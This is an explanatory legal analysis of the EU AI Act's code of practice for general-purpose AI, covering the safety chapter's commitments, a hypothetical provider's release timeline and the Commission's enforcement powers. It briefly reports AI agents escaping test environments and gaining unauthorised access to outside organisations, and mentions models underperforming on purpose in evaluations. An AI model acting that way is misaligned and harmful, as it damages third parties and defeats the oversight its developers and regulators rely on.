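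In privacy law, general validity is about territory. National authorities approve codes of conduct, and general validity lets the Commission extend a code's effect across the EU. An implementing act would have had nothing to extend for general-purpose models, because the AI Act's codes are EU-wide from the start and the Commission alone supervises the providers of those models. A territorial purpose made more sense for the newer labelling code, since national market surveillance authorities enforce many of the duties it covers and might otherwise judge the same measures differently.

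None of these interpretations was ever tested. In July 2026 the legislature deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the ground that the Commission should adopt harmonised conditions only where "strictly necessary". Recital 117 still mentions the power because the 2026 law amended the articles but not the original preamble. Someone who reads only the recital could easily conclude that the Commission still has this power.

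The deletion removes the strongest argument that the Commission could make the EU code binding on companies that never signed it, but the Commission keeps its separate power to impose common rules.

### What reliance is worth without a presumption

The code still changes what a provider has to explain. A signatory can start with measures that the Commission has found to cover the duties. If the AI Office has doubts, it will mostly ask whether the signatory carried out those measures properly. A provider that uses its own method must first persuade the Commission that the method is a suitable way to meet the duty. For the labelling code, the Commission suggests that non-signatories may have to carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the code's, so the regulator could still use a code to assess a company that rejected it.

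The advantage is smaller where the code uses broad language. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, signatories commit to "appropriate safety mitigations" and a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. They also commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which nearly repeats the wording of Article 55(1). The accompanying measures add detail, but a signatory may still have to argue about what is appropriate or adequate for its model. Even a full presumption would give limited help here, because the provider would first have to prove that it had met the commitment.

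The lack of a presumption may also matter less once the Commission seeks to impose a fine, because EU law generally requires an authority to prove the infringement for which it fines a company. Article 53(4) requires providers to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't clearly reverse that rule. A presumption would matter more earlier, when the AI Office is asking questions and deciding whether to accept the answers.

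Signatories could get some further protection from general principles of EU law, such as that of legitimate expectations. A company can invoke this principle if an EU institution has given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that are compatible with the law.

Suppose Corvane, the chatbot company from the earlier example, trains a model with systemic risk and signs the code. Throughout 2026, it evaluates the model exactly as the code describes. In 2027, the Commission concludes that this kind of evaluation misses an important risk. Corvane could not insist on using the old method for ever. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's opinion of August 2025 left the code open to "future monitoring, evaluation, and potential adaptation", so a careful company would have expected changes.

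Corvane would have a better argument if the Commission tried to fine it for what it did in 2026. It could point out that the Commission had publicly called the code an adequate tool and encouraged companies to use it. The Commission would reply that it had assessed the code in general and never promised that Corvane's use of it was sufficient. The Commission could also cite the code's caveat about conclusive evidence. This reply is fairly strong if Corvane knew the evaluation was missing a risk, but weaker if the Commission's only complaint is that the code's method was poor, because the Commission had endorsed that method.

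Case law on the Commission's own guidelines may help a signatory to the code. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that an institution limits its discretion when it publishes rules for its own conduct, and may breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them. The AI Office's guidelines on general-purpose models contain a section on the effects of adhering to a code "assessed as adequate", so a signatory could argue that the same principle applies. The argument would be harder to make from the code alone, because its chairs wrote it as measures for companies, not as rules for the Commission.

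The principle of proportionality could help Corvane challenge an excessive response, but it wouldn't prevent the Commission from finding that Corvane had breached Article 55. It requires the Commission to choose measures that are suitable and go no further than necessary. If Corvane followed the code in good faith and the fault lay in the method, the Commission might have to consider whether asking for a better evaluation would be enough. A large fine would be easier to justify against a company that had signed the code and ignored it.

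The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over these providers until August 2026, and companies that benefit from its generous reading of "approved" have no reason to challenge it. A provider could bring a dispute before the EU courts by contesting a fine. A national court could also refer a question to the Court of Justice, for example in a damages claim where the developer cited the code in its defence. The Commission's guidelines and its assessment of the code would be relevant in either case but would not bind the Court.

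## What does following the EU code involve if nobody approves the result?

A signatory writes its own safety rules, decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, tests its model and releases it. It sends documents to the AI Office along the way, but the code doesn't require it to wait for a reply. Much of the code is broadly worded, so a company that says it follows the code is judging its own work, and the AI Office may later disagree.

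### The three chapters

The transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each. Under the transparency chapter, signatories must give the AI Office their model documentation on request. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, one copyright measure requires signatories to help rights holders find out about the crawlers that collect training data from websites and whether they comply with robots.txt, a file in which website owners mark pages as off limits.

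The safety and security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments and four appendices. The chairs who drafted it had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training uses more than 10^25 floating point operations, or arithmetic steps, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Without an approval stage, the AI Office can object only to what its staff have had time to read. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

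### A timetable for one model

Suppose Corvane, now a signatory, is training a model called Tern. On 7 June 2027 it notifies the Commission that Tern will count as a model with systemic risk. It plans to release the model on 15 September. The table gives the latest dates the code allows.

| Date | Corvane's step | Rule | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Article 52(1) of the AI Act | The notification |
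| 5 July | Approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release | Nothing yet |
| 12 July | Sends the framework | Within five business days of approval | The full text, unredacted |
| 15 September | Releases Tern | Model report due by the time of release | The model report, or an interim version |
| 6 October | Sends the full report, if delayed | At most 15 business days late | The full model report |
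| 15 March 2028 | Updates the report | At least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | The updated report |

Corvane's own managers give the approval on 5 July. Under the chapter, a framework is "confirmed" once it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and those procedures belong to the company. A company that confirmed its framework exactly two weeks before a release could send it to the AI Office only one week before the release. The model report, which makes the case for releasing this particular model, need not arrive until release day.

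Corvane may send the full report late only if it has already sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must explain why Corvane considers the risks acceptable and describe anything about Tern that changes the wider risk landscape. This is the closest the chapter comes to requiring the regulator's consent, but it concerns only reporting. If the AI Office doubted Corvane's good faith, Corvane could still finish the report on time and release Tern the same day.

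### Corvane sets its own limits

The framework is Corvane's rulebook for managing systemic risk (Commitment 1). The chapter prescribes its topics, but Corvane decides what to write on each. Corvane must set out when it will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level that any of them has reached so far.

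The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. There are only a dozen or so such providers, so their own practices largely determine the minimum. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose definitions it has little power over. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt similarly argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision.

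Companies can't just agree on a low standard, though. A signatory that relies on a particular method must record why it chose it. If Corvane had copied a weak industry practice, it would struggle to show that it had gone beyond best practice.

Corvane next identifies the systemic risks that Tern poses (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
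- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. If it concludes, for example, that the effect on users' mental health isn't a systemic risk, it doesn't have to assess that effect further, but its model report must still describe how it looked for risks.

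For each compulsory risk, Corvane defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that Tern has not reached (Commitment 4). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its framework, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the second tier might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third might find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and exploit them without human help. Another signatory could draw these lines elsewhere. The code requires signatories to justify their tiers but doesn't specify the tier at which a model is too dangerous to release.

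### Testing Tern and deciding to release it

Corvane must evaluate Tern with at least state-of-the-art methods (Commitment 3). Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its risk scenarios could, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

Outside experts must also test Tern, with two exceptions. Corvane can skip outside testing if Tern is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the chapter's conditions for a safe reference. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified experts, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

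Corvane itself decides whether an applicant is qualified and independent. The glossary rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, but it would be hard to judge whether an evaluator that earns a third of its income from Corvane meets that standard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report from an AI Office workshop on such requirements.

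Suppose Corvane has decided that a model reaches its unacceptable cyber tier once it can solve 50 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Tern solves 38 per cent. The chapter requires a safety margin, so Corvane adds 10 percentage points in case its tests missed some of Tern's ability. The total of 48 per cent is below the threshold, so Corvane accepts the risk. With a margin of 15 points, the total would have been 53 per cent, and Corvane would have had to add safeguards and assess Tern again before going ahead.

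The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and take account of uncertainties, such as weak tests or safeguards that users may get around. Corvane may have chosen 10 points for a good scientific reason, or so that Tern could launch on schedule. Either way, it can report that it applied a safety margin and that Tern passed.

The choice of safeguards is also largely Corvane's (Commitment 5). The chapter suggests filtering outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages. The safeguards Corvane chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

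The rules on protecting the model from theft are more concrete (Commitment 6). Corvane must plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must encrypt Tern's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, with at least 256-bit security, and check at least every six months who has access to them. Corvane may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its model report.

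### What the AI Office can learn

Corvane must give the AI Office a detailed model report (Commitment 7). In it, Corvane must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, when they would stop being acceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Corvane may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

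Signatories must describe how they decided to proceed and keep track of their other key decisions in case the AI Office asks (Commitment 10), so it is a little unfair to argue, as Martino Lena does, that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the public sees, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

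The chapter doesn't require the AI Office to respond to a model report, so Corvane cannot treat silence as approval. If the report leaves questions open, the AI Office can use its legal powers to demand information. It first used those powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### After the release

Corvane must keep monitoring Tern. Unless Tern is similarly safe to an earlier model, Corvane must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Corvane decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and publishes the criteria for choosing them. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These findings are among the few sources of information about Tern that Corvane doesn't write itself.

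Suppose Corvane learns on 8 November that attackers used Tern to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a regional power grid. It has two days to send the AI Office an initial report (Commitment 9). The limit would be five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Corvane must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

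These are the firmest deadlines in the chapter, but they also depend partly on the company's judgement. The first period starts when Corvane becomes aware of Tern's involvement. The last starts when Corvane has adopted corrective measures, so somebody has to decide whether those measures were good enough to count.

At least once a year, Corvane must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and list any times it failed to follow the framework. The chapter requires Corvane to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but doesn't expressly require it to send this assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

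### Who holds which responsibility?

Commitment 8 shows how much interpretation even a detailed measure can need. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- oversight of the company's whole approach
- ownership, which means managing the risks day to day
- support and monitoring of those who manage them
- assurance to the board, or a similar body, that the arrangements are adequate

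Measure 8.1 of the code then describes an arrangement under which it is "presumed to be fulfilled". A board committee or other suitable independent body handles oversight. Executives who run risky activities such as research are responsible for the resulting risks. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also be responsible for those activities. Somebody such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, not compliance with the AI Act.

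At Corvane, the chief safety officer handles support and monitoring but also leads the team that builds Tern's output filters. Read literally, the measure may forbid this, because the filters are part of the product and the executive who handles monitoring must stay out of product development. But the measure's apparent purpose is to separate the people who check risks from those who create them, and filters reduce risk, so the arrangement seems consistent with that purpose. It would conflict with that purpose if the officer's bonus depended on Tern launching in September.

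Even if the arrangement falls outside the list, Corvane hasn't necessarily broken Measure 8.1. It can argue that its allocation suits its structure, since the measure lets signatories assign responsibilities "as suitable" for their organisation. Signatories also have to follow the list only "as appropriate" for the risks their models pose.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, addresses how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is "greatest" there. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the measure's purpose, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also notes how the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities for companies and a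 detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

By then the code was 15 months old, and the AI Office had been able to enforce the underlying duties for nearly three months. Signatories had already needed to decide who held each responsibility. The checklist's legal weight is also uncertain. A recital in the chapter requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", but a report of recommendations may not count as such guidance. In practice, a company that followed the checklist would be in a good position if the AI Office questioned its arrangements.

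The transparency chapter's Model Documentation Form is much easier to check. Corvane uses it to record facts about Tern, such as its release date, size and licence, and the computing power and energy used to train it. These have definite answers, unlike whether a safety margin was "appropriate", on which competent engineers may differ. An official can see within minutes whether Corvane has filled in every field, and two officials would probably agree. The answers could still be wrong, and the chapter separately requires signatories to ensure the information's quality and integrity.

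The form is easy to check partly because filling it in takes little judgement. A provider could complete it perfectly for a dangerous model. The parts of the code that matter most for safety are harder to turn into a form, because the right test for Tern may not exist until someone at Corvane designs it.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and the AI Office discuss such questions in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories established and the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the taskforce is meant to "facilitate a coherent application of the Code". At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could use data on real-world use of their models to monitor risks after release.

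The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses. Some companies reserve the right to develop more capable models if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one, reasoning that their own model would then add little extra danger. The safety and security chapter doesn't mention such clauses. It allows signatories to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, but it lets them write the criteria. According to CADE, the AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

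This helps signatories by showing how the regulator interprets a point the text doesn't address. But they must also judge what counts as exceptional. If two of Corvane's competitors released models beyond its cyber limit in the same month, Corvane might well call that exceptional, while the AI Office might see it as normal competition.

Views the AI Office expresses in the Taskforce don't change the code. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the AI Office may facilitate a formal update, and signatories then decide whether to sign the new version. But the AI Office can issue guidance on concepts in the code, so a view it first expresses at a meeting could later become official.

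### What OpenAI has published about its adherence

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The company wrote that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. As examples, it cited extensive testing before release, published reports on its major models and the use of outside experts. OpenAI didn't match these practices to the code's individual commitments, so the post is of little use for checking whether the company follows them.

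The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more informative because readers can compare it with the code. OpenAI also uses it to meet a Californian law on frontier AI. Much of it follows the code closely, including the yearly assessment, the plans to correct any failures to adhere, and a requirement to hold back a model whose remaining risks are too high. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which is a cautious way to apply a safety margin.

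OpenAI departs most clearly from the code on harmful manipulation. The code requires capability tiers for all four compulsory risks and allows other criteria only for risks outside that list. OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It also writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, whereas Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for each risk. OpenAI argues, perhaps rightly, that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand for risks such as influence operations, but the code still requires the tiers.

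Other differences are smaller:

- OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The code makes outside evaluation compulsory unless one of the two exceptions applies.
- OpenAI will skip a six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code's exception applies only if they have not changed at all, and it also covers the model's tendencies and the tools and access it has.
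- OpenAI gives oversight of systemic risk to the whole board of its Irish subsidiary, which is its provider in the EU. The list in Measure 8.1 refers to "a specific committee" of the board or a "suitable independent" body, so it is debatable whether this arrangement fits.

None of this proves that OpenAI has failed to follow the code. The published document is a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to the full framework, which may contain more. The European Commission also told early signatories that it would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment. But it gave that assurance because the code was new, so the assurance becomes less relevant with time. Based on the published text alone, OpenAI would have the most to explain about manipulation.

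Independent researchers have mostly examined the companies as a group. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading companies' public documents with the third draft of the safety and security measures. The comparison provides a baseline from around the time the final code appeared, but it cannot show how well signatories have followed the code since. Policy documents are also better evidence of a company's promises than of its practices.

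GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* covers one of the compulsory risks and finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate it and report it to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so their results are hard to compare. GovAI also finds that evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public releases and given less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's risks. The AI Office might therefore read complete model reports from two companies that both say they follow the code and still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

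## What can the EU still investigate and punish?

The Commission keeps all its enforcement powers over a provider that follows the EU code. It can demand documents, test the model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the provider. Following the code mainly affects what the Commission chooses to examine and how easily it can show the fault needed to impose a fine.

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out that enforcement. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act. The table lists the Commission's powers from mildest to most severe, based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

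| Power | What triggers it | Does following the code help? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. | No, though a signatory should already have many of the documents. |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The provider's answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. | Only indirectly. Good records may make an evaluation unnecessary. |
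| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The provider needs to do more to comply with Article 53 or 54, or an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. | It is evidence of compliance, but no answer to a serious risk. |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers the step "necessary and appropriate". | It may help the provider argue that a milder step would be enough. |
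| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to cooperate with one of the powers above. | It is evidence that the provider took care, but no excuse for failing to cooperate. |

These powers don't yet cover every model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act.

### Demanding information

The AI Office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice" (Article 89). A business that builds products on a model can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office against the model's provider. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office has also launched complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Mätzler.

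The Commission can request the documents that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the request, it must give the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

A signatory cannot refuse to send a document just because the code doesn't require it. In the earlier example, Corvane told the AI Office that it had added a safety margin of 10 percentage points to the test results of its model, Tern. The Commission could ask for the raw results, the names of the people who chose the margin and any earlier drafts that proposed a larger one.

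### Testing the model

If Corvane's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of Tern after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if Corvane's answers are complete.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which weaknesses they are looking for.

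The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto.

A Commission evaluation could remove much of the freedom that the code gives Corvane. In Corvane's own tests, Tern solved 38 per cent of the hacking tasks, below the company's limit of 50 per cent. If the Commission's experts gave Tern better tools and it solved 61 per cent, Corvane's report would be wrong by the company's own standard, and the Commission would not have to argue that the limit was too generous.

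### Requiring changes or removing the model

After such a result, the Commission could ask Corvane to add safeguards under Article 93(1)(b). It can do this when an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, even if the company hasn't breached the Act. Corvane might therefore have to change Tern despite having followed every measure in the code.

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but doesn't mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. On a literal reading, the Commission could not use it to tell Corvane to repeat a poor risk assessment, although it could fine Corvane for the same failure. The Commission could also ask Corvane to withdraw Tern, since Article 93(1)(c) doesn't expressly require a breach or an evaluation. The omission of Article 55 may be a drafting mistake, like the similar slip in recital 41, but the legislature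 left it in place in July 2026.

The Commission calls these steps "requests", but it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. Article 94 gives providers some protection by applying a rule from EU product law, which requires the authority to give its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

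Providers can also negotiate. If Corvane offers during a structured dialogue to add safeguards, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Corvane would avoid a contested finding, and the Commission would get the safeguards without having to win an argument about what "appropriate" means. If Corvane breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen fining proceedings.

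In urgent cases, the Commission's procedural regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely on the initial evidence, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A signatory could try to rebut the prima facie finding with its records under the code.

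A company might also challenge the Commission's power to block a product before proceedings begin. The AI Act authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings, and neither obviously includes such a power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that its regulation merely provides for urgent cases. This is plausible, but Article 93 refers to requests, while the regulation refers to orders.

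### Imposing fines

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of its turnover. For other breaches of the Act, Article 99 caps smaller companies' fines at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. Article 101, which governs fines for model providers, has no such rule, though it requires fines to be proportionate.

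The Commission may fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Following the code probably helps most here. If Corvane carried out measures that the Commission had publicly assessed as adequate, the Commission would struggle to show that Corvane should have known they were not enough. But in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about privacy fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. So Corvane could not use the code as a defence if its own engineers had warned that the tests were missing a serious risk.

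The Commission can also fine a provider for obstructing it, for example by failing to answer a request, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. A signatory with an excellent safety record could therefore face a large fine for a careless answer. "Periodic penalty payments", which build up until a company complies, appear in Article 101 only in the rules for calculating the amount. The article never clearly authorises them, so the Commission may be unable to impose a daily penalty on a company that stalls.

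Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. It must also take into account any commitments the company made in a code. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. A signatory should therefore keep its test records well beyond the few months in which a model is commercially important.

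### Three ways to challenge a signatory

If a company says it follows the code, the Commission could still allege that the company left out a measure, carried one out badly, or broke the law despite doing everything in the code.

Suppose Corvane released Tern without outside testing, even though neither of the code's two exceptions applied. The AI Office could investigate because the Act lets it monitor adherence to the code. But the Commission couldn't fine Corvane just for leaving out a measure, since Article 101 allows fines for breaches of the Act, not of the code. Corvane could no longer rely on the code on that point, but it could try to show that its own testing was an adequate alternative. To fine Corvane, the Commission would have to conclude that this testing fell short of Article 55.

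The complaint the Commission has most clearly said it will pursue is that a provider is not following a code it claims to follow. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that for providers that follow an adequate code, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence.

Now suppose Corvane did appoint outside testers but gave them only four days and basic tools. It would nominally meet the requirement for external evaluation, but the testing would be too weak to show what Tern could do. The law clearly allows the Commission to challenge this. Since the code requires evaluations to be at least "state-of-the-art", the Commission could argue that Corvane had departed from the code and breached Article 55.

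The Commission's first questions to companies suggest that it will pursue poor implementation too. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions cover security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. A company could not properly answer that question just by showing that it has a security policy.

The hardest case is a provider that follows the code fully and still breaches the Act. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code allows two days for an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Suppose Corvane learns on Monday morning that attackers have used Tern to shut down a power grid, and sees from its logs that they are preparing to attack a second one. It reports on Wednesday morning, within the code's limit, but the second grid failed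 overnight. The Commission could argue that any delay was "undue" once Corvane knew a second attack was being prepared.

The law allows that argument because the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has not said that it would bring such a case, and its stated focus on adherence to the code suggests that it rarely would. It also seldom needs to, because so much of the code depends on words such as "appropriate" that the Commission can usually describe an inadequate safeguard as a failure to follow the code. A signatory can defend itself much more easily where the code sets a fixed number, such as the two-day limit.

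### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers with a small staff. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

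On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, companies with models that pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

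Not every provider received a security request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained this by saying the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Informal cooperation may therefore spare a company some formal questions, whether or not it has signed the code.

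The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for leaving it unanswered. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine, so companies would be unwise to treat the letters as optional.

The most serious cases concern two signatories. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

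The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies information requests, which became public in October. It has since asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission is also asking about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control.

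On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company and no finding that either had broken the Act.

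Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but the Commission can use most of its other powers, such as testing a model or requesting safeguards, before it does so. It could also close the case without a fine.

If the Commission proceeds, it will probably accuse the companies of assessing or containing risks badly, rather than of ignoring the code altogether. The code's measures on loss of control and security would both be relevant, but the Commission would have to formally accuse the companies of breaching the Act.

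Another difficulty is that both companies disclosed their incidents in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, although their duties under the Act had already applied for a year. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on whether the companies' risk assessments and security were still inadequate after 2 August, which may be one reason it is asking what they have changed.

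### Is the Commission too slow?

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports complaints about the speed and resourcing of enforcement, including from an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines.

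Four months from gaining powers to preparing a formal case isn't slow by the Commission's usual standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. But Corvane might replace Tern several times in two years, so a fine could punish the company without making its current model any safer. Interim measures and binding commitments are better suited to that problem.

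The criticism about staff is stronger. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the code's chairs assumed, a team of 36 working on nothing else would have two to seven people for each. According to the open letter, the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify. The code increases that need because it gives the AI Office long reports that only specialists can assess.

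The Commission is trying to buy some of this expertise from outside. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* announced in July that the EU would seek extra evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, and aim to have it working by 2027. Until then, the AI Office probably has to choose a few models to examine closely and accept much of what other companies tell it without checking.

### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

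The planned investigations may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a company's tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question in October about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

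The Act's wording strongly supports the argument that the exclusion covers such escapes. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. It concludes that the Act has a structural gap because its drafters were thinking of finished products.

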